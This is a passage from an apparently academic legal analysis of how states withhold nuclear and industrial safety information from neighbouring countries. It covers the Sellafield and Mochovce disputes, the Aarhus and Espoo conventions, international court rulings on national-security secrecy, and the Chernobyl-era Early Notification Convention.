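Neither the majority nor Griffith sorted the fourteen categories by their relevance to the sea. The tribunal could have done so, excluded the price and the number of employees, and then asked Britain to justify withholding the output and the number of shipments. That approach seems a better reading of article 9(2) than rejecting all fourteen categories or accepting both reports in full.

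Griffith would have held the further hearing on confidentiality, which Britain might have won, instead of ordering Britain to hand over the figures.

### Withholding information without an exception

At that hearing, Britain would have had to defend its reasons under article 9(4), and the tribunal would have had to examine the figures. The majority said that a decision on article 9(3)(d) would require a detailed look at the contents. Ireland had also proposed partial disclosure, such as a total instead of each customer's order, or a price range instead of an exact price. Because the majority held that the figures fell outside article 9(2), Britain did not have to consider any of this.

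A narrow definition of the information owed can therefore let a state withhold information without a secrecy exception, and can let it withhold more than such an exception would. An exception for commercial secrets covers only commercially sensitive information, but a narrow definition can also exclude harmless information, such as the size of a workforce. It also shifts the burden to the neighbour, which has to show that information it has never seen is relevant.

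A state could make the same argument under the prevention articles, because they require it to share only relevant information. The owner of a pesticide plant could say that its annual output is a business figure with no relevance to safety, although output helps determine how much of a toxic chemical the plant stores. A treaty can prevent this by naming the disputed kinds of information in its definition. The majority conceded that Ireland's claim might arguably have succeeded under some of the newer texts it had cited.

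Ireland did better under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2001 it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the convention, to stop Britain from commissioning the plant. The tribunal refused on 3 December, and BNFL commissioned the plant on 20 December. But the tribunal's order required the two governments to cooperate, "exchange further information with regard to possible consequences for the Irish Sea", monitor the risks and, as appropriate, devise measures to prevent pollution.

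This order defines the information by what it can reveal about harm, whether it comes from a safety study or a business plan. Ireland could use the order to ask about extra discharges from THORP, though probably not about the price of fuel. The order contains no exception for secrets, but it does not specify how much detail Britain had to provide. The OSPAR award left the order in place, so Britain could keep the reports redacted and still owe Ireland some of the facts removed from them.

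## Nuclear plant safety documents withheld from neighbours in Europe

The Sellafield tribunal never ruled on Britain's claim of confidentiality. Two bodies examined a claim of secrecy at Mochovce, a nuclear power plant in Slovakia, and disagreed. In 2017 the Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention, the treaty Ireland had tried to rely on in the Sellafield case, found that Slovakia's rules on nuclear secrets breached the treaty. But in 2023 a Slovak court upheld the nuclear regulator's refusal to give unredacted safety documents to Global 2000, an Austrian environmental group.

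### The Slovak rule

The authorities first permitted units 3 and 4 of the Mochovce nuclear plant in 1986 and reconsidered the terms after Slovakia joined the Aarhus Convention. The anti-nuclear network WISE reports that Global 2000, Greenpeace, the Slovak group Za Matku Zem and the Viennese association Ökobüro complained to Slovak courts and to the Convention's Compliance Committee. They objected that construction had gone ahead before the public had a proper say, and the Committee agreed. A later complaint, ACCC/C/2013/89, concerned access to documents during the permit procedure.

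The Slovak regulator, ÚJD, relied on the country's Atomic Act. A 2011 amendment defined documentation as sensitive if someone could use it to plan the disruption or destruction of a nuclear installation, and so endanger public safety and cause environmental or economic damage. The judgment of the Regional Court in Bratislava (2023) quotes two versions of the rule on disclosing such documentation. Under the older version, it "shall not be made public". Under the version in force from 1 August 2017, the authority must release the document after removing the sensitive information.

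The word "could" makes the test easy to meet, because an attacker could make some use of almost any fact about a reactor. The Act also covers the documents that matter most for judging the danger. ÚJD's *Directive on Identification and Removal of Sensitive Information from Documents* (2021) lists them, including the safety reports, the operating limits, the commissioning programme and the probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are.

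This directive is the latest version of ÚJD's internal instructions to staff on what to black out. The August 2016 version, which ÚJD applied to Global 2000's request, sorted sensitive facts into classes marked T, P and L, apparently for technology, processes and the human factor.

### What article 4(4) of the Aarhus Convention allows

Under the Aarhus Convention, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. Article 4(4) lets the authority refuse if disclosure "would adversely affect" one of eight interests, including "international relations, national defence or public security". Another is the confidentiality of commercial and industrial information, but only where the law protects it "in order to protect a legitimate economic interest", and subject to a special rule on emissions.

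"Adversely affect" is an easier test for a government to meet than "vital", the word in article 14 of the prevention articles. But article 4(4), unlike article 14, requires authorities to interpret every ground for refusal restrictively, taking into account the public interest in disclosure and whether the information relates to emissions. They must also release whatever they can separate from the secret part, and give reasons for refusing the rest.

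The Committee has applied the commercial exception to state-owned companies like the one at Sellafield. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarises its findings. In a Romanian case, the Committee accepted that public bodies can have legitimate economic interests. In a Hungarian case, it held that the exception is narrower for a state company that counts as a public authority. It has also rejected copyright as a reason for withholding environmental impact studies as a class.

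Commercial secrecy played little part at Mochovce. The operator, Slovenské elektrárne, joined the court case as the owner of the documents, but ÚJD justified its redactions by citing the risk of an attack.

### Blanket categories and case-by-case weighing

The Committee adopted its findings on Slovakia on 19 June 2017. As Schneider and Andrusevych summarise them, ÚJD's directive declared whole categories of nuclear-related environmental information confidential, with no possibility of release. It also did not require officials to interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly, or to consider the benefits of disclosure and whether the information related to emissions. The Atomic Act told authorities to consider the public interest in withholding information, rather than the public interest in disclosing it. The Committee found a breach of article 4(4) and of article 6(6), which entitles the public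 to see the information relevant to a permit decision.

An official who applies a blanket category only has to decide whether a fact belongs to it, so a category such as "location of buildings" keeps the canteen's location secret along with the control room's. Weighing each case means considering how much the particular fact would help an attacker, what the public would gain from it, and whether the dangerous part can be withheld and the rest released. In a case against the European Community, the Committee said that the Convention requires disclosure if the public interest is significant and the harm relatively small. In a Romanian case, it expected the authority to go through the material document by document.

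A list of sensitive subjects can be lawful. The Committee has asked states to make the criteria for exceptions as clear as possible, so that officials have less room for arbitrary refusals, and a list can help with that. Slovakia's list was a problem because officials could not release a listed item even when there was a good reason to.

The best argument for blanket categories is that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. ÚJD's directive gives the example of a published statement that staff inspect some equipment every six months. Anyone who also learns that an inspection is taking place would know how long a saboteur would have before the next one. An official who judges each fact separately could release both.

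This is a weakness of case-by-case weighing, but the argument has no obvious limit. The current directive applies it to birthday congratulations in company newsletters and to meal-voucher records. Global 2000 similarly objected in court that every object in a nuclear plant has some theoretical relation to its safety. An official can account for combinations of facts by checking what is already public before releasing a new one, which takes more work than consulting a list but still allows disclosure.

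Nobody can appeal against the Committee's findings. According to the Council of the EU, findings endorsed by the Meeting of the Parties are an official interpretation of the Convention and bind its parties. Schneider and Andrusevych include the findings on Slovakia in their collection, which contains only endorsed findings.

### What ÚJD blacked out

On 30 August 2017, ten weeks after the findings, Global 2000 asked ÚJD for the unredacted text of eight passages in the application to commission units 3 and 4. ÚJD released the tables on radioactive waste from operating and dismantling the plant. It withheld all or part of the requested text in the other six passages, which the table combines into five subjects.

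| Subject of the passage | What ÚJD withheld | Why Global 2000 wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Water for fighting fires | Names and locations of pumps and buildings, routes of the water, how the extinguishing systems start | To see whether the plant had enough backup pumps and whether they would survive an earthquake |
| Industrial wastewater | Names of monitoring instruments and of the equipment that produces the wastewater | To learn how much water and radioactivity the plant would discharge |
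| Control systems for liquid radioactive waste | Names and locations of equipment, method of control, automatic interlocks | To judge the power supply and its backup in an accident |
| Systems for severe accidents, including emergency coolant | Main components, earthquake resistance, links to outside sources of coolant, volumes and temperatures | To judge whether the plant could cope with a loss of coolant, as Fukushima could not in 2011 |
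| Fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms | Their radioactivity in the spent fuel pool and interim store | To assess which isotopes could escape and what they would do to people's health |

ÚJD gave much the same reasons throughout, saying that an attacker could use the facts to find their way around the plant, identify the most important equipment, choose tactics and check information from other sources.

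On wastewater, the two sides seem to have argued about different things. Global 2000 wrote about discharges and cancer, but the court listed only labels of instruments, equipment and buildings as withheld. Foreign residents do not need those labels to assess a discharge. The group reasonably complained that removing the labels made many passages unintelligible, but ÚJD could have solved this by replacing each label with a neutral one, such as "pump A".

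The withholding of the earthquake ratings and the fission product data is harder to judge. A neighbour needs the ratings to assess whether the safety systems would work after an earthquake, but an attacker could use them to find the weakest part. The amount of radioactivity sets an upper limit on what an accident could release, so emergency planners abroad would want to know it early on. ÚJD said it withheld this information because the quantity, activity and location of the fission products would help a terrorist choose tactics. It could perhaps have released a total for each isotope and kept the locations secret.

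### The Slovak judgment

ÚJD refused the request on 12 September 2017. Its chairperson rejected Global 2000's appeal on 16 October in a 122-page decision, and the group sued that December. The Regional Court dismissed the action on 16 February 2023, by three votes to none and without a hearing. The public could inspect the application only between March and June 2017, more than five years before the ruling, so a win in court would have come too late for that consultation.

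The judges agreed with ÚJD that labels, locations, earthquake ratings and the functions of equipment are operational information and therefore not environmental information. The Sellafield majority had rejected Ireland's request on similar grounds. The argument is weaker in ÚJD's case because the Aarhus Convention's definition covers activities "affecting or likely to affect" the environment, and a pump that prevents a meltdown clearly affects what a reactor may release. The Committee had also treated the facts in ÚJD's categories as environmental information.

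The court also held that public security outweighed the group's interest in the information. It relied on a 2000 UN guide to the Convention, which says that states "may categorically exclude certain information from disclosure". That guide is older than the Compliance Committee, which rejected unconditional secrecy for whole categories of information in its 2017 findings. Global 2000 had cited those findings, and ÚJD had replied that they were not binding. The court did not discuss them in its own reasoning.

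Global 2000 had complained that ÚJD's 122 pages repeated identical reasons and only looked like an individual assessment. The court disagreed, because for each withheld fact ÚJD had stated how someone might misuse it, what would follow and how great the risk was. Those are all reasons for secrecy, but an EU directive on environmental information, which the court accepted as binding, also requires authorities to weigh the public interest in disclosure "in every particular case". The court said that ÚJD had tested proportionality, but it did not identify what the public would have gained from any of the facts.

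ÚJD said that only five people had come to inspect the documents, which it took as evidence that the public had little interest in the matter. That count is a poor measure of the public's interest in disclosure, because one engineer who finds a fault in a cooling system can benefit everyone living nearby, and those five people saw only redacted versions.

The court noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had called ÚJD's directive very detailed and a good framework for judging sensitivity. This assessment is useful evidence that the categories reflect real security concerns, but it doesn't establish whether a foreign resident's need to know can ever outweigh those concerns. Global 2000 had asked the judges to refer the interpretation of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, but they decided the case themselves.

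### What ÚJD changed

The current directive follows much of what the Committee asked for. It requires officials to consider each request individually, interpret restrictions narrowly, and take into account the public interest in disclosure and any link to emissions. The Committee had found these requirements missing, so ÚJD must have added them later.

The same document still lists eight groups of "typical sensitive information which is not made public", including the results of risk analyses, the number of buildings and the quantities of chemicals and radioactive materials. The employee who prepares a document for release must remove sensitive information in line with that list, and a head of department then reviews the removals, but the rules for these two steps do not mention the public interest.

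The risk analysis behind the list also leaves out the value of the information to the public. For each group of facts, it records the value to an attacker, the likely use, the consequence, and a risk rating that ÚJD itself calls subjective. An official can now release a listed fact, but the instructions cover only how to assess the harm.

ÚJD has changed its position more on the formal requirements for requests. The Committee had said that demanding a certified electronic signature for every emailed request would seriously limit access to information. In *Decision No. 139/2019 P* (2019), on an appeal by Global 2000, ÚJD acknowledged that strict signature rules could be a disproportionate barrier for a foreign group.

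Slovakia's environment minister, Ján Budaj, also thought the secrecy excessive. TASR's *Environment Minister Wants to Declassify Information Concerning Nuclear Energy* (2020) reports his complaint that an amendment under the previous government had increased the amount of classified nuclear information, and that even his own ministry lacked access to it. He promised a new amendment. A foreign government would normally consult the environment ministry about an impact assessment, so the secrecy could leave the ministry unable to answer.

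### Silence under the Espoo Convention

Governments can also seek a neighbour's safety information under the Espoo Convention, but article 2(8) preserves national secrecy laws. The convention's Implementation Committee reviews whether states comply. Lithuania and Austria have both complained of missing information under the convention, but by their own accounts their neighbours had simply not supplied it, rather than withheld it under secrecy laws. Their disputes therefore give little guidance on how much article 2(8) allows states to withhold.

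Lithuania began taking part in the cross-border assessment of Belarus's Astravets nuclear plant in 2008. 15min's *Espoo committee* reports that Lithuania's environment minister complained that Belarus had left many official questions about nuclear safety and environmental requirements unanswered. Lithuania complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011, and the Committee drafted its conclusions in March 2013.

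In August 2023, Austria told Ukraine that it did not consider their consultations complete because it had not yet received the final decision on the activity in question. The Espoo Convention Implementation Committee noted this and regretted that Ukraine had not answered a letter from the Committee.

A state can often withhold information more easily by not answering a request than by claiming a secrecy exception. A government that invokes article 2(8) has to point to a national law, and its neighbour can dispute whether that law covers the document. If the government does not answer, the neighbour cannot tell whether the information is secret, embarrassing or non-existent. The neighbour can still complain about the lack of an answer, as Lithuania did, but Lithuania waited almost two years for even draft conclusions.

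Article 2(8) would be a weak defence in either dispute. A secrecy law might justify withholding the position of a cooling pump, but it would hardly justify refusing to answer any questions about safety standards. It would not justify withholding an entire final decision either, because a state could black out a sensitive paragraph and send the rest.

### What the foreign public and a foreign government can obtain

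Global 2000 could request the Mochovce documents without Austria's help because the Aarhus Convention gives foreigners the same right to request information as residents. The authority must answer within two months, and an applicant can have a refusal reviewed. According to the European e-Justice Portal, Slovak law also allows people whose standing comes from the Convention to become parties to nuclear permit proceedings.

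The group has obtained useful information simply by asking. In October 2022 it asked the regulator, ÚJD, about alleged sabotage at Mochovce. ÚJD (2022) replied within about a week that it knew of no sabotage, but confirmed, despite the embarrassment to the plant, that the operator had found damaged cables, some cut right through.

The Espoo Convention entitles a foreign government to more information than the Aarhus Convention gives the public, from the first notification to the final decision, without having to ask. But Espoo's article 2(8) does not require the state of origin to weigh a secret against the neighbour's safety, whereas article 4(4) of Aarhus does. Under the treaty texts, the environmental group Global 2000 therefore has a better argument against a Slovak secrecy law than the Austrian government does.

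In practice, the Austrian government may still be able to see more than Global 2000 can. If ÚJD releases a document to Global 2000, it must be prepared to release it to anyone, including an attacker. Austria could promise to keep the document confidential, so ÚJD's main reason for secrecy is much weaker in its case. The Bratislava judgment concerned disclosure to the public, so Slovakia could not rely on it alone to refuse to show Austria the earthquake ratings in confidence.

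Governments also question one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members review each other's national reports. In *Answers to Questions on National Report of the Slovak Republic* (2026), the Slovak regulator ÚJD responded to a request for details of how the country had made its reactor containments tighter. It said the upgrades at Mochovce included measures for flooding the reactor shaft and new seals on penetrations and protective doors, to meet severe accident conditions.

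ÚJD published that answer, so it evidently thinks it can describe some of its defences against a severe accident without helping an attacker. The answer comes close to the general description that the prevention articles call for even from a state with secrets to protect. To check whether the measures would work, a neighbour would still need figures such as the coolant volumes and earthquake ratings that ÚJD withheld from Global 2000.

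## Courts faced with documents withheld for national security

In the Mochovce case, a national court accepted its own regulator's claim that disclosure would help an attacker. International judges need not defer to a government in this way, but they usually cannot force it to produce documents. Between 1949 and 2019 they ruled on five security claims that bear on article 14. None of the disputes concerned a hazardous plant, and the last was about trade routes rather than documents. These rulings are still the closest precedents for article 14's security ground, because no court appears to have ruled on that ground itself.

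### British naval orders in the Corfu Channel case

Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. Albania said it had known nothing about the mines and accused Britain of violating its sovereignty by sending the ships. Warships may use an international strait without permission if their passage is "innocent", but Albania argued that this passage was a show of force and a spying mission.

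In *The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949), the Court asked Britain for a naval squadron's orders, which had the short title XCU. The commander of one destroyer had reported that his crew studied the Albanian defences "with reference to XCU". According to the judgment, the British agent pleaded naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders.

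The Court said it could not draw from this refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and did not open fire even after the explosions. The judges found, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice was less lenient with Albania than with the United Kingdom. The Court accepted that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory, and that control of the territory does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim state from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

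Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers five months earlier. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. The experts sent a blacked-out boat past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather at the time.

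The Court's different treatment of the two states is partly justified, because the independent evidence counted against Albania and in favour of Britain. But the Court did not apply its rule on liberal inferences to Britain's naval orders, even though Britain controlled them as completely as Albania controlled its coast.

The British files stayed closed for decades. Hansard (1981), the record of the British parliament, includes a question about 101 withheld items on the case and another twelve that the government had retained for an undetermined period. After the government released the Admiralty orders, Carty (2004) printed them in full in *The Corfu Channel Case – And the Missing Admiralty Orders*. The squadron was to use the channel to "test the Albanian reactions". The orders listed five suspected gun positions and arranged for spotter aircraft from a carrier, with any "retaliatory action"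 expected to be over within an hour. They also forbade the ships to act unless the Albanians committed a hostile act.

Parts of the orders were sensitive, such as the radio frequencies and the reference to a secret intelligence handbook. But the internal minutes Carty quotes show that ministers and officials mainly feared losing the case. In January 1949 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, advised that its security objections were not strong enough to rule out showing the orders to the Court alone. Officials also considered blacking out the sensitive passages. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, had called the refusal a "suppression of evidence" but went along with it. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided to withhold the orders. Carty concludes that the British agent misled the judges about what the orders probably contained.

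Disclosure might not have changed the result. The Court already knew from other documents that Britain had wanted to test Albania's attitude, and it considered this compatible with innocent passage.

### Closed review in the Blaškić case

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council created to try war crimes, was better placed to demand documents. In the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, prosecutors sought thirteen categories of documents from Croatia and its defence minister. They believed the documents would prove that Croatia had taken part in Bosnian Croat operations in 1992 and 1993, according to *Subpoena Appeal Hearing* (1997), a report by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. Croatia refused, citing its sovereignty and national security. The trial judges upheld the demand on 18 July 1997 and gave Croatia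 a month to comply (ICTY, 1997).

Croatia appealed, and in October the appeal judges ruled that the tribunal could give states binding orders to produce evidence but could not call them subpoenas. They rejected a blanket right to withhold documents, saying in a passage quoted by IWPR that it "might jeopardise the very function of the International Tribunal".

The judges accepted that states have real secrets and designed a procedure for checking them. The state gives the documents to one judge, who examines them in a closed hearing without the prosecution or the defence. The state supplies certified translations so that the tribunal's translators don't have to see the papers, and nobody makes a transcript. The judge returns documents that are irrelevant or not relevant enough to justify the risk to security. The state may black out parts of the rest if a senior official signs a statement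 giving the reasons.

The appeal judges also provided for cases where a state did not want even the judge to read one or two documents because they were highly sensitive and barely relevant to the trial. The responsible minister then had to swear to having personally examined each document, describe it briefly, and explain why it was secret and why it hardly mattered to the trial. If the judge found the reasons unconvincing, the tribunal could formally find that the state had failed to comply and report it to the Security Council, since it had no means of its own to punish a state.

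Four of the appeal judges wanted a single judge to read the documents. Karibi-Whyte (1997), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Adolphus G. Karibi-Whyte*, dissented on the method of review, and IWPR reports that he wanted the whole trial chamber to read them. Having three judges read the documents instead of one makes a leak more likely but reduces the chance that something is overlooked.

Both versions have the drawback that the party seeking a document cannot argue about its contents. In a case about a pesticide plant, for example, a judge reading the reaction conditions without expert help would probably not notice that the cooling system was too small. The judge would need an engineer, who would also have to be trusted with the secret.

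The procedure would have worked fairly well for the British naval orders. The Admiralty had no convincing security objection to showing them only to the Court, but British lawyers feared that the Slav judges would pass on the contents. Letting a single judge read them might have addressed that concern, and would have left Britain with little reason to refuse except the risk of losing the case.

### Serbia's defence council records

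The International Court of Justice used no procedure like this when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide over the war of 1992 to 1995. Bosnia had redacted minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army, and asked the Court to obtain the full text. Serbia answered that its government had classified the redacted passages as a military secret and that the Yugoslavia tribunal had protected them on national security grounds.

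The Court did not order Serbia to produce the passages. In its February 2007 judgment, it pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's records. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, gave much the same account in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* The Court also noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions, but did not say whether it had drawn any.

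The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that it had committed the genocide or been complicit in it. The blacked-out passages in Serbia's Supreme Defence Council documents could have affected the finding on commission and complicity, which depended heavily on how far Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces.

Al-Khasawneh (2007), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, argued that the Court should have required unedited copies of the documents and, if Serbia refused, drawn inferences more freely. He thought it reasonable to expect that the documents would have helped answer the central questions.

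His criticism is persuasive, because plenty of evidence on other points does not make up for a missing record on the one in dispute. The gravity of the charge is a better defence of the Court. In 1949 it refused to find that Albania had colluded in the minelaying because "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. This is a good reason not to infer genocide from blacked-out lines, but it does not justify the Court's failure to request the documents. Had the Court asked Serbia for them and been refused, it would have taken formal note of the refusal under article 49 of its Statute.

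Later reports suggested that the omission may have mattered. Balkan Witness, a collection of links on the Yugoslav wars, lists a November 2007 article by Edina Becirevic, who wrote that transcripts published in Montenegro contained hints that the ruling may have been wrong. She had only glimpses of the transcripts, so this is weak evidence of what the full minutes would have proved.

### Good faith and the duty to give reasons

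In 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file of its investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, under a 1986 treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters. Borrel was a French judge who had died in Djibouti. Article 2(c) was self-judging, since it allowed a state to refuse if it "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents and material from another case.

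The International Court of Justice held that even this wide discretion was subject to good faith. It therefore examined whether the French judge's reasons fell within article 2(c), and found that they did. It did not inspect the documents to see whether their release would harm France. The *Declaration of Judge Keith* agreed that the Court could examine the reasons but called this power "very limited".

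Djibouti had asked, as a fallback, for the file with certain pages removed. The Court declined to order this, according to a summary by IHRDA, an African human rights institute. France had said that the intelligence material ran through the entire file.

France nevertheless lost on one point because it had not given Djibouti reasons for its refusal, as article 17 of the treaty required, according to the Court's press release, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008). The Court added that citing article 2(c) without a brief explanation would not have been enough. In a passage quoted by the International Law Observer, it said that giving reasons lets the refusing state show its good faith and may help the other state modify its request. The judges considered their finding against France a sufficient remedy. They did not order France to publish the reasons, because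 these had become public since the dispute began.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel went further in reviewing self-judging clauses in 2019. According to its report, *Russia* (WTO, 2019), Ukraine had been unable since January 2016 to send goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across its border with Russia. Russia invoked article XXI(b)(iii) of GATT, which allows action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in time of war or another emergency in international relations. It argued that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked the clause.

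The panel disagreed and, as the Canadian Bar Association explains, decided for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. A state may define its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. Mayer Brown (2019), a law firm, notes that the panel also let the state judge whether its measures were necessary, again subject to good faith. In practice, the panel asked whether the restrictions could at least plausibly protect the interests Russia had named. It found that they could and ruled in Russia's favor.

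That is a lenient test. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether Russia applied them in good faith. It adds that panels might demand more where the dispute is far from the "hard core" of war. But a state can have a plausible security reason alongside a less respectable one. Britain's naval orders contained real secrets, so its refusal to produce them would probably have passed a plausibility test even though security was not its main reason.

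Article XXI(a) of GATT lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The clause does not require an emergency, so a panel could probably review a refusal only for good faith.

### Whether judges should draw adverse inferences

A court draws an adverse inference when it treats a state's refusal to produce a document as evidence that the document would damage that state's case. The main argument for doing so is that a state otherwise gains by withholding the documents that hurt it most.

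The British files support this argument. Carty reports that the government's lawyers weighed the risk of an adverse inference against "the certain harm of disclosure" and chose the risk. In January 1949 Shawcross asked that the solicitor general, who was presenting the case, be free to produce the orders if the Court made disclosure practically unavoidable, for example by saying that it could not regard the passage as innocent without them. Attlee refused, but told the solicitor general to ask for instructions if this happened. A clear warning from the judges would therefore at least have made the government reconsider.

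Fairness supports the same conclusion. If a victim state may rely on inferences because it cannot enter the other state's territory, it should arguably be allowed to do so when it cannot see documents in that state's archives.

But a refusal may have an innocent explanation. A navy might withhold orders because they contain radio frequencies, even if the rest of the document would help it win the case. Its opponent could exploit this by asking for papers that it knows the navy cannot release. Judges may also guess wrongly about what a document contains. The trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years, but the appeal judges cut this to nine in 2004, after evidence that helped his defence had emerged from Croatian archives. Inferring that the missing papers incriminated everyone involved would have been unfair to him.

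Article 14 gives the state of origin a right to withhold security information, and holding every refusal against the state would greatly weaken that right. But the right only allows a government to keep a document secret, and does not require its neighbour to believe what it says about the danger. A reasonable compromise would be for a court to draw an inference against the state only if the state has also refused closed review without good reason and other evidence supports the same conclusion.

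The Rome Statute, the treaty through which states created the International Criminal Court, similarly allows judges in some circumstances to draw an appropriate inference about a fact when a state withholds evidence. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) nevertheless describes the treaty as more protective of state secrets than the Blaškić ruling.

A court could also infer a risk of pollution from weaker evidence than it would need to infer genocide. Suppose the state of origin says that a pesticide plant is too small to endanger anyone but will not disclose its capacity, even to a judge. Satellite pictures of large tanks and a record of frequent chemical deliveries might then be enough to show that the plant poses a significant risk and that the state should have notified its neighbour.

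An inference drawn from a state's refusal to produce documents would help the neighbour win a case or obtain compensation, but it would not give the neighbour's hospitals the name of the chemical. The neighbour does not need a judge's permission to assume the worst, for example by planning for the most toxic chemical the plant might store. This may be sensible, but it can be expensive, and the neighbour may still order the wrong antidote.

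### Applying the rulings to article 14

Article 14 is not self-judging, so a court should review a refusal under it more strictly than the judges reviewed France's refusal or Russia's restrictions. But judges may be reluctant to do so. In 1949 the Court did not test Britain's plea of naval secrecy, although its Statute contains no exception for secrets.

The Corfu Channel and Bosnian rulings concerned evidence for judges. Britain had no duty to send Albania its naval orders before the ships sailed, whereas the prevention articles require a state to inform its neighbour of a risk before any accident. A state of origin could cite the two cases to argue that courts tolerate military secrecy, but a court's reluctance to demand a document during a trial does not settle what the neighbour should have received earlier.

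The Djibouti ruling gives some support to a duty to explain a refusal under article 14, but France's duty came from an express treaty article. A government could argue that the treaty's drafters would not have needed that article if good faith already required reasons. The Court's account of why states should give reasons still fits article 14 well. For example, a neighbour told that only the valve plan of a pesticide plant is secret can ask for the tank quantities instead. Since article 14 requires good-faith cooperation, a court would probably expect the refusing state to name its ground and briefly explain it.

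Djibouti's request for an edited file would also have had a better chance under article 14, because the residual duty would have required France to consider which pages it could release. A court would have found it hard to accept a general statement that there were secrets throughout the file without some checking.

The larger obstacle is finding a court with jurisdiction. Britain and Albania signed a special agreement to take their dispute to the International Court of Justice, and France consented to Djibouti's case only after Djibouti had filed it. Bosnia relied on a disputes clause in the Genocide Convention, Ukraine used the WTO's compulsory procedure, and the Yugoslavia tribunal got its powers from the Security Council. The prevention articles provide none of these routes to a court and offer states only the fact-finding commission in article 19.

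Even a compulsory procedure may not change what a powerful state does. In 2019, the trade law blog post *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* predicted that the United States would probably not comply with a ruling against the steel and aluminium tariffs it had imposed on security grounds. WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in December 2022, and the United States said it would keep them.

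A fact-finding commission could still use a closed review like the one in Blaškić. One member with relevant technical training could read the withheld documents and tell both states whether the published estimate of the danger was sound, without revealing the details. The Sellafield tribunal similarly let Ireland's independent lawyers read the full reports under a promise of confidentiality. Article 19 does not oblige the state of origin to open its files to the commission, so the review would require that state's consent.

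The UN Watercourses Convention requires states to give its fact-finding commission the information it asks for. But the convention's secrecy exception also covers these requests, so a state could still refuse to show the commission anything vital to its defence.

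## Radiation accidents and outbreaks with a military link

Emergency duties are stricter because a country downwind of a radioactive release needs information within hours, whereas the judges in the Blaškić case could wait months for Croatia's documents. Article 17 of the prevention articles requires notice without delay, and the secrecy exception in article 14 probably does not apply to it. The main treaty on nuclear accidents contains no secrecy exception. Its drafters instead protected military secrets by leaving accidents with nuclear weapons out of the duty to notify.

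### Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention

A reactor at the Soviet power plant at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, fallout on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. Swedish officials traced the fallout to the Soviet Union and asked the Soviet government about it. The government admitted the accident that evening in a statement of a few sentences. Chernobyl generated civilian electricity, so the government was concealing an embarrassing accident more than military information.

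Governments then turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body for civilian nuclear power. The IAEA's drafting record, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), reports that experts from 62 states wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks that summer. The convention entered into force in October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reports 136 parties, including four international organisations.

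Article 1 sets out which accidents a state must report. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lists these sources:

- any nuclear reactor "wherever located";
- any nuclear fuel cycle facility or radioactive waste management facility;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste;
- radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and related research;
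- radioisotopes that generate power in space objects.

The entries for reactors and fuel cycle facilities make no exception for military use, so they cover nuclear submarine reactors. The Swiss expert called this the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities. The list omits nuclear weapons and weapons tests, and seems to omit radioisotopes that power military equipment on Earth.

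The accident must also have caused, or be able to cause, a cross-border release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Convention does not define this threshold. The Dutch expert pointed out that the state where the accident happened would be the first to judge how significant a release was and whether it would reach another state. He thought any accident serious enough to trigger extensive protective measures outside the plant should count automatically, and he read article 1 as implying this. Italy wanted states to report every accident and repeated that view when it ratified the Convention in 1990.

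If both conditions apply, the state of origin must "forthwith" report the accident and its nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then promptly supply any further data it has, including the cause, the composition and quantity of the release, the weather forecast and monitoring results.

### Voluntary notice of accidents with weapons

For other nuclear accidents, article 3 provides only that states "may notify". India, Argentina, France, Greece, Iran, Japan and Spain had wanted to cover every accident that could harm another state. The American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one, for reasons of national security. He also argued that weapons accidents were not hazardous enough to need detailed rules. The experts agreed on article 3 at the end of the negotiations, after Washington authorised him to accept it.

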